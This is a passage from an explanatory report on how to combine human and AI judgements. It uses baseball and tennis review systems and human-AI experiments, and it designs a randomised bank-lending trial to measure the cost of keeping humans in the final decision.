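Running out of challenges can't explain most of the loss. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined only calls where the team still had a challenge. When the umpire missed by one to three inches, batters challenged 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, won 59% of their challenges over the season, compared with 49% for batters.

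But the fear of running out of challenges seems to affect players. In Baseball Reference's figures up to mid-June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning but only 36% in the ninth, when they had little reason to save one.

Without a limit on challenges, players would lose nothing by challenging every call that went against them, and every call goes against one of the teams. A challenge takes 15 to 20 seconds, CBS Sports reports, so the current number of challenges adds little more than a minute to a game. Challenging all of the roughly 146 calls would add 36 to 49 minutes. Having the machine make every call would avoid those delays and give the same rulings as having it review every call, because ABS ignores the umpire's call.

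The 1.347 runs are measured against umpires who had no help, so they are not the efficiency loss defined at the start. By the copying argument, an umpire who heard the machine's ruling first could make the final decision without losing accuracy. The baseball figures show the value of the machine's measurement and how much of that value is lost when people decide when to use it.

### Why the league did not automate every call

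The league began testing full automation in 2019 and later used it in the minor leagues. The machine made every call and sent it to the umpire through an earpiece. From 2022 the league tested challenges alongside full automation, and by 2024 it had settled on challenges.

The history of these trials by Wang and colleagues suggests that accuracy did not decide the matter. In a survey the league ran in 2024, people gave these preferences:

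| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires make every call | 38% | 30% |
| Machine makes every call | 8% | 23% |

One objection to full automation was that it would end *pitch framing*, the catcher's skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Framing works only if a person makes the first call. Some catchers owe part of their careers to it, and many fans consider it an art. The challenge system keeps framing and adds another skill, knowing when to appeal.

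The trials also couldn't show how much more accurate the machine was than umpires, because the league was still deciding what counted as a strike. The league widened the machine's strike zone from 17 inches to 19, then narrowed it again, and tried setting the top of the zone at different heights, from 51% to 56% of the batter's height. It tracked how each setting affected strikeouts and walks, because fans wanted more action.

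South Korea's top league, by contrast, has automated every call since 2024, as Lee and colleagues note. By the machine's standard, Major League Baseball could have removed between 24 and 74 more errors per 1,000 calls by doing the same. It accepted those errors to keep a game that players and fans preferred, much as a firm might accept some loss of accuracy to give applicants a human decision.

### How tennis officials changed when a machine could overrule them

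So far the calculations have treated the umpires' first calls as fixed. But people may decide differently when they know a machine can overrule them.

Professional tennis offers a test because it introduced a similar challenge system in 2006. Officials call a ball in or out, a player may challenge the call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye makes the final ruling, which appears on a screen the whole stadium can see. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed even before players were allowed to challenge calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used Hawk-Eye's records to compare officials' first calls in 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it.

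The table shows what happened per 1,000 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. The figures are rounded and not adjusted for differences between matches.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Out balls first called in | 56 | 62 |
| In balls first called out | 83 | 63 |
| All wrong first calls | 139 | 125 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 0 | 34 |
| Wrong calls left standing | 139 | 90 |

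Challenges corrected about 28% of the wrong first calls, which is within the range estimated for baseball. Total errors fell by 49, but only 34 of those came from corrections. The other 15 came from officials making fewer wrong first calls.

With review, the kind of mistake officials made changed more clearly than the number of mistakes. After adjusting for differences in shots and matches, Almog and colleagues found that officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often with review when the ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line. Without review, they made that mistake about a quarter of the time. When the ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often with review, though that change alone could be due to chance.

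Officials seem to have avoided calling close balls out, probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is usually over and the challenger wins it. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Within matches, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call. This reaction was stronger than their shift toward "out" calls after a reversed "in" call.

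The evidence is good but not conclusive. The tour didn't introduce review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played before those with it. Among tournaments with matches in both groups, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

People may also take less care when a machine can correct their mistakes, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts when the AI has the final say. With review, the tennis officials' adjusted error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower overall, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their error rate rose by 7.3 points on serves that landed within 20 mm of a line. The officials also faced public embarrassment if the machine reversed their calls, while a loan officer would not if software quietly corrected their decisions.

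### Did baseball's umpires react in the same way?

Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026 and estimated where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and how consistently they applied it. In 2026 the edge moved inwards, towards the machine's zone, by more than the earlier trend predicted, while consistency only continued its existing trend. Dave Roberts, who manages the Los Angeles Dodgers, told an interviewer in April that umpires were concentrating harder because nobody wants to be embarrassed. The findings suggest instead that umpires changed where they draw the zone.

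As in tennis, one type of error accounts for most of the change. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on 42% of the most common type of fastball when it passed just outside the machine's zone, compared with 25% in 2026. Their rate of calling balls on pitches just inside the zone stayed at about 15%. The league also changed its official definition of the zone in 2026, so the threat of review may not have caused all of the change.

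Umpires also reacted briefly to individual reversals. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone near that edge for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

These findings show that Zhong's rule can mislead when people's error rates depend on their position. In tennis, applying the same correction rates to the calls officials made without review would have predicted 102 wrong calls left per 1,000, but the actual figure was 90. Although the prediction was too high, it could still understate the harm from the errors. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' behaviour would have made review less valuable if wrongly calling a ball in did more than about four times as much harm as wrongly calling it out.

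A bank could see a similar shift. Suppose its AI can easily reverse a loan officer's refusal, but reversing an approval means withdrawing an offer from a customer. Officers might then refuse more borderline applicants and rely on the AI to approve the creditworthy ones.

### What does not carry over to firms

The machine is never wrong in these baseball figures because its measurement defines the correct call. The league's written rules describe a three-dimensional zone that depends on how the batter stands. ABS uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set by the batter's height. A curveball that clips only the front of the written zone is a strike under the rulebook but a ball under ABS. Wang and colleagues explain that the league chose the flat zone partly because umpires rarely called such pitches strikes. Judged by the rulebook, the machine would sometimes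 overturn a correct call. A bank's AI cannot define which borrowers will repay, so some of its reversals would be mistakes by any standard.

Umpires and players learn the machine's call within seconds. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have, so its loan officers would find it much harder to tell whether the AI was right to overrule them. They may also have soft information about a borrower that the AI lacks, whereas an umpire has no private information about where a pitch went.

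Baseball also has someone ready to object to either kind of error. A wrongly called strike hurts the batter, a wrongly called ball hurts the pitcher and catcher, and all of them saw the pitch. If a bank copied the challenge system and let applicants decide which cases reached its AI, it would correct some wrongful refusals but almost none of the bad loans, because a borrower whom an officer wrongly approved would not appeal.

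## Taking the human's judgement before showing the AI's

A baseball umpire calls each pitch before learning what the machine measured. Firms that use AI usually do the opposite. A loan officer, for example, sees the AI's score and then makes the final decision. This gives the officer authority, but it also lets the AI's answer influence the officer's judgement. A bank could remove that influence and keep the officer's authority by collecting the officer's judgement before showing the score. This would avoid less of the efficiency loss if more of it comes from the authority itself.

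### Two officers, one AI and a tie-break

In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people and an AI judge each case without seeing one another's answers. At a bank it would work like this:

1. An officer and the AI each judge the application separately.
2. If they agree, their decision stands.
3. If they disagree, a second officer judges the application, and that judgement is final.

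At least one person chooses each outcome, so the design would probably satisfy a rule that a person must decide each case, but not the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

Let p_H be the probability that an officer is right and p_M the probability that the AI is right. If their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

p_H p_M + p_H²(1 − p_M) + p_H p_M(1 − p_H)

The first term covers cases where the first officer and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second officer agrees with that one. Suppose officers are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. The terms are then 68%, 9.6% and 13.6%, so the tree is right 91.2% of the time. It needs a second officer for 29% of applications. A majority vote of three officers would be right 89.6% of the time and would need an average of 2.3 officers per application.

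The tree departs from the AI only when both officers disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two officers who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. With independent errors, the formula reduces this to a condition on the odds of being right:

p_M / (1 − p_M) < [p_H / (1 − p_H)]²

Officers who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the tree is more accurate than the AI until the AI's odds reach 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. If the officers are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. Above these limits, the bank loses accuracy by letting two officers overrule the AI, even though neither has seen its answer.

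Shared errors lower the limits. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of the applications the first officer gets right, but on only 65% of those the first officer gets wrong. For the second officer, the figures are 90% and 40%. Each is still as accurate overall as before.

| Who tends to share the first officer's errors | Tree's accuracy | Applications needing a second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 91.2% | 29% |
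| The AI | 88.8% | 21% |
| The second officer | 85.6% | 29% |
| Both | 84.4% | 21% |

With both kinds of overlap, the tree does slightly worse than the AI alone, at 85%. Overlap between the officers does more damage, because the second officer often repeats the first one's mistake when breaking the tie. Overlap between people also seems to be more common. In five of the six datasets Berger and colleagues examined, people's judgements were more like one another's than like the machine's.

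### The tree against AI advice

A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. The researchers took more than 41,000 judgements from earlier experiments, paired up people who had judged the same case without AI, and calculated what the tree would have decided. They didn't run the tree with real teams.

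| Task | Tree's gain over AI advice, in points | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 1.49 |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.7 | 1.35 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 2.2 | 1.22 |
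| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 0.3 | 1.30 |

The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. In four datasets, the gain could be due to chance.

The tree needed about a third more people per case. At the invented bank from the start of this report, an officer takes 30 minutes to judge an application alone and 18 minutes with the AI's advice. The tree would add about 370 officer hours per 1,000 applications, which would cost nearly $15,000. It would pay for itself if it prevented more than about seven mistakes in those 1,000 applications.

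Most of the gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. People who received its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers chose the correct answer 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more than it lost.

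These rates imply that advised people were right in about 73.5% of cases, compared with 77% for both the AI alone and the tree. On average, they lost accuracy because of how they handled disagreement with the AI. A design that still required human approval would have avoided this loss.

That average includes tasks where the AI was weak, such as judging headlines, where it was right 52% of the time. Requiring human approval still lowered accuracy when the AI was stronger. In the six datasets of the first paper, which covered skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events, the tree beat a three-person majority vote by 2 to 10 points and used 28–44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

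The comparison with AI advice also changes two things, because the tree adds a second person as well as keeping judgements independent. A fairer test would let the advised person consult a colleague too. In six of the ten datasets, the advised people had already judged the same case without AI. Having an officer commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then letting the same officer revise it, may therefore achieve little. The tree's advantage may come mainly from a different person settling the disagreement.

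### When the tree did worse

The tree's performance depends heavily on the tie-breaker's accuracy. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their accuracy without AI in the five studies that allowed the comparison. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was from the bottom third, and by 5.6 points if the first person was also from the top third. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. A bank should give the tie-breaks to its best officers, who would see only the disputed applications.

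The researchers also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations, such as highlighted words. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. In three of the 11, the comparison group was easier to beat because it saw highlights or examples but not the AI's answer.

All three comparisons that the tree lost involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, barely above chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its accuracy rate did 6 points better than the tree. If errors are independent, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, 17 points below the AI alone. Keeping people's judgement independent doesn't help when they have almost no skill at the task, because it only preserves their mistakes.

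### How far experts correct a score they have seen

Firms that show people the AI's answer first rely on them to correct its mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and the others saw one that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

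| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, colleague's mark | Average remaining error, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Although the list made the fair mark easy to work out, teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh and less than about 40% when it was too lenient. The AI label increased the remaining error on harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers, but made no clear difference to the error on lenient marks.

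Most of the remaining error also occurred when teachers thought a colleague had set the mark. A bank could therefore have much the same problem when one officer reviews another's decision. But no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing one. Some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair mark.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks unchanged because they saw the AI as competent. That explanation fits poorly with the survey, in which teachers rated human markers as more able than the AI in both cases. The stakes were also low, since teachers earned only a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. Because every suggested mark was wrong, the experiment can't measure the new-error rate or give a quality score.

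### Letting a formula decide last

The tree counts every judgement equally, so an officer who is barely sure has the same vote as one who is certain. A firm that is free to let software make the final decision can also use how confident each officer is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that weights each judgement by its confidence, much like the rule that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to fact-checkers' reports.

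For a loan, the formula would be:

log odds that lending is right = b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M

Here x_H is the officer's confidence, positive for "lend" and negative for "refuse", and x_M is the AI's confidence, signed the same way. The weights b come from past cases with known answers. Suppose b₀ is 0, the officer's weight is 2 and the AI's is 3. If the officer says "lend" with a confidence of 0.9 and the AI's answer is "refuse" with a confidence of 0.4, the sum is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. This gives a 65% chance that lending is right, so the bank lends. If the AI's confidence were 0.8, the sum would be −0.6 and the bank would refuse.

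A person can improve such a formula even if they are less accurate than the AI, under two conditions. Their confidence must be *calibrated*, meaning that they are right more often when they feel surer. They must also make different errors from the AI.

Yáñez and colleagues checked both conditions in a task where neuroscientists and language models had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The scientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high. The same items tended to be hard for the different models, but other items were hard for the scientists. Adding a scientist's judgement improved every combination of one, two or three models, although the models were more accurate than the scientists. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a scientist no longer reliably helped.

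Adding a person also helped in a second task, recognising objects in very noisy images, where most of the machines did better than people. Confidence ratings made no difference there, so combining different judgements was enough.

The results don't show that people would still help today's models. The researchers used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, and avoided stronger models and test items on which the machines' lead was larger. They expected that a far better machine might gain nothing from human help. They also didn't test people who decided after seeing the models' answers, so the study doesn't measure how much better the formula is than letting a person make the final decision. A lender fitting the weights would also face the selective labels problem described earlier.

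### The average over older systems

Most experiments on people working with AI have tested the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems tested.

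The results are in standard deviations, which allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring. A negative number means the combination did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
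| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decisions is statistically significant.

The −0.54 figure is more informative than the overall average about what firms lose when a human must make the final decision, because it compares people who had AI advice with the AI alone in cases where the AI was better than the person. Where the person was better, the firm could have left the final decision to a human by letting the person decide without help. But −0.54 isn't the efficiency loss either, since few of the experiments looked for the best way to leave the final decision to a human, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Choosing the better of two measured scores also tends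 to favour whichever got lucky, which makes the combination look worse than it is.

One set of experiments shows why people's skill relative to the AI's matters. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

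These averages describe systems that are now several years old. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results. By 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The shortfall is based on the 171 results that also reported how the AI scored by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only an association. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models it covers are probably older than the ones firms now use.

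There are also exceptions to the average. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which was right 71% of the time. People may also improve if they can learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 reanalysis of the experiments in the 2024 review, found that human-AI combinations tended to beat both the human alone and the AI alone when people received explanations and learned the right answers afterwards. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two. A firm could give its staff that feedback within days on invoice checks, but not on loans.

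## How to measure the loss in a firm

None of the studies described so far tested every arrangement on the same stream of cases in a working firm, and many did not test the AI working alone. A bank could measure its efficiency loss by running an experiment on its own applications.

### Five arrangements, assigned at random

The bank would send each new application at random to one of five groups.

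| Group | Who decides | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | An officer who doesn't see the AI's assessment | The officer's decision |
| AI alone | The AI | The AI's decision |
| AI, then human | An officer who has seen the AI's assessment | Both decisions |
| Human, then AI | The AI, which receives the officer's decision and notes | Both decisions |
| Selective automation | The AI if it is confident, otherwise an officer | The AI's confidence and the final decision |

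The AI should score every application, even where nobody sees the score. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls such a tool "silently deployed". The hidden scores show how often the officers and the AI make the same mistakes. The bank should also record how many minutes officers spend on each application.

Someone then has to establish the right answer without relying on the human's decision or the AI's. For a loan, the bank can use repayment by a fixed date. For an insurance claim, the insurer could ask a panel of specialists who see the complete file but not the decisions. A panel that saw the AI's answer might be influenced by it, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

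Before the trial, the bank needs a pilot to find a good version of each arrangement, because the choice of AI and what it shows people can greatly affect how well they decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which four AIs were each right 66% of the time. People who received their advice were right between 67% and 78% of the time, and did better when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions with different kinds of recommendation. People who received the best kind, which was designed to influence them only where they were uncertain, did better than people alone and better than the best algorithm alone.

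The bank should then test the chosen versions on new applications, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their second stage. Otherwise luck would exaggerate the winner's lead. If three arrangements were equally good and each decided 1,950 cases, the one with the best results would look about half a percentage point better than it was.

### Estimating the correction and new-error rates

The data for c and n come from the two groups in which one party reviews the other's decision. The table shows what the bank would see if each of these groups handled 2,000 applications and the rates matched those in the earlier worked example.

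| | Officer reviews the AI | AI reviews the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions received | 176 | 324 |
| Wrong decisions fixed | 106 | 259 |
| Right decisions received | 1,824 | 1,676 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 109 | 67 |
| Correction rate, c | 60% | 80% |
| New-error rate, n | 6% | 4% |
| Quality score, with 95% margin of error | 10 (8 to 12) | 20 (16 to 25) |

The margins of error don't overlap, so this bank could be fairly confident that the AI has the higher score.

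Average accuracy alone doesn't show how often reviewers fix the AI's mistakes or how often they spoil its right answers. In one group in *Beyond Accuracy*, the AI was right 66% of the time and people who had its advice were right 73% of the time. Reviewers would produce that result if they fixed 30% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled 5% of its right answers, or if they fixed 59% and spoiled 20%. The quality score is about 6 in the first case and 3 in the second, which could change who should make the final decision. To tell the two cases apart, the bank has to record every decision before and after review.

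These figures describe each reviewer in second position. Measuring c and n for a reviewer in first position requires an earlier decision for that reviewer to check, such as one made by a crude income rule. But an officer's rates when checking the crude rule aren't directly comparable to their rates when checking the AI, because the mistakes that get past the AI are probably harder to spot.

A better test keeps the cases the same. The bank gives officers the crude rule's decisions to review, telling a random half of the officers that their decision is final and the other half that the AI will review it next. Any difference in c or n beyond chance then comes from the officer's position. In the best plan in *Optimal Integration*, people in later positions concentrate on avoiding new errors, so n is the main rate to compare. If the rule gets 30% of decisions wrong, about 2,700 applications in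 each half would be enough to detect a fall in n from 6% to 4%.

The bank can also put its measured rates into the gap formula and compare the prediction with the actual difference between the groups. If the formula predicts a difference of 2.4 points and the groups differ by only 1 point, the rates probably change with position in the order, or the officers and the AI tend to miss the same things.

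### How many cases the bank needs

For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The bank needs about 1,950 independent cases per group, or 9,750 for all five groups, to tell an error rate of 8.99% from one of 6.59%.

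Smaller gaps require far more cases to detect. In the worked example, the human who made the final decision worsened the AI's results by only 0.19 points. Detecting that difference would require about 345,000 cases per group, so most firms could show only that the harm was small.

The formula also treats each case as independent evidence, but a careless officer makes mistakes on many files. To allow for this, the bank multiplies the number of cases by:

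1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per officer, and ρ measures how similar the results of one officer's cases are, from 0 to 1. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and each officer handles 100 cases, all in the same group. The multiplier is 2.98, so a group needs about 5,800 cases and 58 officers. Even with 1,000 cases per officer, a group would need about 41 officers. A bank with 60 officers couldn't run several such groups at once.

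Such a bank could instead have every officer work under every arrangement, so that a careless officer affects the results for each arrangement about equally. Agarwal and colleagues did this, and their margins of error allowed for answers being similar when they came from the same person or concerned the same statement. The disadvantage is that habits formed under one arrangement can carry over to the next.

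### Converting errors to money

If an average error costs $500, the 2.4-point gap in error rates between the two orders is worth $12 a case. Having an officer go first and the AI last prevents 2.2 errors per 100 cases compared with the AI alone, which is worth about $11 a case. Adding the officer therefore saves money only if the officer's time costs less than that, which at $40 an hour means spending less than about 16 minutes on each case. The human-last order produces more errors than the AI alone, so it would cost the firm more even if the officers were unpaid.

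If the arrangements make different mixes of errors, the bank can work out a break-even cost ratio. Suppose that, per 1,000 applications, one arrangement makes 10 fewer bad loans than another but refuses 30 more good borrowers. The first is better only if a bad loan costs more than three times as much as a wrongful refusal. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this method to report the range of cost ratios over which each arrangement does better. A bank's managers may find it easier to agree that the actual ratio is above three than to agree on its exact value.

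The bank should use the same costs to set the AI's cut-off before the trial begins. Under McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, if a bad loan costs $4,000 and a wrongful refusal $1,000, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is at least 80%. It would make less profit with a cut-off chosen for accuracy alone.

### When the bank never learns what refused applicants would have done

A bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so it cannot directly count the applicants it wrongly refused. Random assignment solves part of this selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a trial can measure the difference in errors between two randomly assigned groups without outcomes for the people refused. Applicants who would repay are about equally common in both groups, so the group in which more of them received loans must have had fewer wrongful refusals.

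| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 46 |
| Approved and repaid | 650 | 674 |

Group B made 4 fewer bad loans and refused about 24 fewer good borrowers, so it made about 28 fewer errors. The bank still doesn't know how many good borrowers either group refused.

This calculation needs a larger trial because one group may receive more good applicants by luck. With figures like these, the bank would need roughly 9,000 cases per group, instead of 1,950, to detect a gap of 2.4 points. The calculation also assumes that an arrangement affects repayment only through the decision to lend, so it would fail at a lender like the one in Zhejiang, where officers and the AI set different loan sizes and interest rates.

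Random assignment doesn't help if the law or the bank's own policy forbids a group in which the AI decides alone. The bank can then calculate *bounds*, meaning the best and worst results the AI could have had. Suppose officers approved 50 applicants whom the AI would have refused, and 20 of them defaulted. The officers made 20 errors on these applicants, and the AI would have made 30. Suppose the officers also refused 60 applicants whom the AI would have approved. If all 60 would have repaid, the officers made 60 errors and the AI would have made none. If all 60 would have defaulted, the officers made no errors and the AI would have made 60. Across both groups, the AI would therefore have made between 50 fewer errors than the officers and 70 more.

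Bounds are narrower when people refuse few of the cases that the AI would approve. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied them to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. In the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judges without the recommendation required bail against its advice in only 9.4% of cases, so few outcomes of this kind were unknown. Although no group followed the recommendation automatically, the bounds showed that doing so would have led to more errors than leaving the decision to judges, mainly through unnecessary bail. The researchers present these results as an illustration because the trial data were incomplete. The risk score used only age and criminal history,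 but a large language model also did worse than the judges.

If the bounds are too wide, the bank can approve some applicants at random. In the loan example, the AI would have made fewer errors than the officers if fewer than 25 of the 60 disputed applicants would have defaulted. If the bank lends to 20 of the 60, chosen at random, and 5 default, the best estimate is that 15 of the 60 would have defaulted and the AI would have made 20 fewer errors than the officers, though 20 loans are too few for a firm answer. Applicants whom every arrangement would refuse don't affect this comparison, but the bank must approve some of them to estimate c and n, because it needs to know how many wrong refusals reached the reviewer. Random approvals cost money, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm them, so the bank should keep these loans small.

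A bank that won't lend at random can compare its strict officers with its lenient ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used this approach for bail decisions. Suppose applications reach officers at random, and lenient officers approve 800 in every 1,000 while strict officers approve 600. Of the strict officers' 600 loans, 48 default. The bank takes the lenient officers' 800 loans and removes the 200 that the AI rates as riskiest. If only 36 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the AI was better than the strict officers at choosing whom to refuse. The bank knows the outcome of every loan in this comparison. Since the AI starts from loans that an officer approved, this tests an AI-last arrangement in which the AI may refuse applicants but not approve them.

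Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct an algorithm for outcomes that nobody had observed. The correction made the algorithm's predictions more accurate. A lender could use the same approach to build a better AI for the trial.

### Rare errors and errors that every copy makes

The most expensive errors may not occur during a trial. If a group handles 1,950 cases without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 650. If a disastrous error costs $1 million, one extra disaster in every 83,000 cases would cancel a gain of $12 a case. To rule out a rate that high, the bank would need about 250,000 cases without a disaster.

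The bank can look for such errors by building difficult test files, for example with forged documents or incomes in the wrong currency. It can also run applications from an earlier crisis through each arrangement. These tests show which errors get through but not how often such files arrive. To learn that, the bank needs to keep a log of large losses and near misses long after the trial ends.

An AI may also make many similar errors at once, because every copy has the same weaknesses, whereas weaknesses vary among human officers. In the clustering formula, the AI is effectively one employee who handles every case. More applications from the same month would therefore give the bank little information about how the AI would perform if a large employer changed its payslips and the AI misread them all. The bank can compare each arrangement's worst week with its average week, and run a different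 model on the same files to see which mistakes only one AI makes. It can also plant the same error in many test files and measure how long the officers take to notice the pattern. If the person making the final decision catches one such error in ten, that may be enough to alert the bank, even if that person doesn't improve decisions on ordinary files.

### Skill, effort and the effects of long use

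After months of use, officers may come to trust an AI too much or too little, or forget how to work without it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose that some decision makers always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. The table uses invented figures to show what a bank could learn by comparing officers in the sixth month.

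| Officer's history with the AI | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 84% |
| Gets it for the first time | 90% |
| Has had it throughout | 88% |
| Had it until now and has just lost it | 81% |

The AI raises accuracy by 6 points at first, but the gain falls to 4 points after long use. Officers who lose access to the AI are 3 points less accurate than those who never had it, and this gap directly measures lost skill.

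Randomising case by case can hide these changes. An officer who sees the AI's assessment on half their files gets only half the exposure, and any habits they form can affect the other files too. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result if officers come to trust the AI too much, start to ignore it or learn when to rely on it. Their design, in which some officers start or stop using the AI partway through, avoids this bias but needs more officers, because those who switch contribute less to the basic comparison. They developed it for people who make the final decision, but a bank could adapt it to AI-last by staggering the dates on which the AI starts to overrule officers, then checking whether the officers' own first judgements get worse.

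The bank can measure effort more directly by counting phone calls, documents opened and minutes spent. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long their fact-checkers took, whether they used outside sources and whether they clicked on the search link. All three measures were 9–11% lower when the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability.

### Customers and people outside the firm

Customers may value a human decision even when it is no more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had the final say over the AI's advice, and the researchers measured how closely customers followed the advice. For loans, a bank could tell applicants truthfully who had decided and compare how many accepted an offer, complained or came back for another loan. It should do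 this in a separate trial, because knowing who had decided might affect whether applicants in the main trial repaid, and the calculation for refused applicants would then no longer work.

The trial should also count harm to refused applicants. In the Arizona State University lending experiment, encouraging officers to question the AI reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, ASU News reports. A bank that tracked only its default rate would have noticed almost no benefit. A year later, the bank running the trial could survey a random sample of consenting applicants from each group and ask whether they had borrowed elsewhere, at what rate, and whether they had lost a home or closed a business. The Colorado researchers similarly judged child-protection decisions by hospital records. The bank should calculate the efficiency loss with and without these costs,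 because the best arrangement for the bank may not be best for everyone affected.

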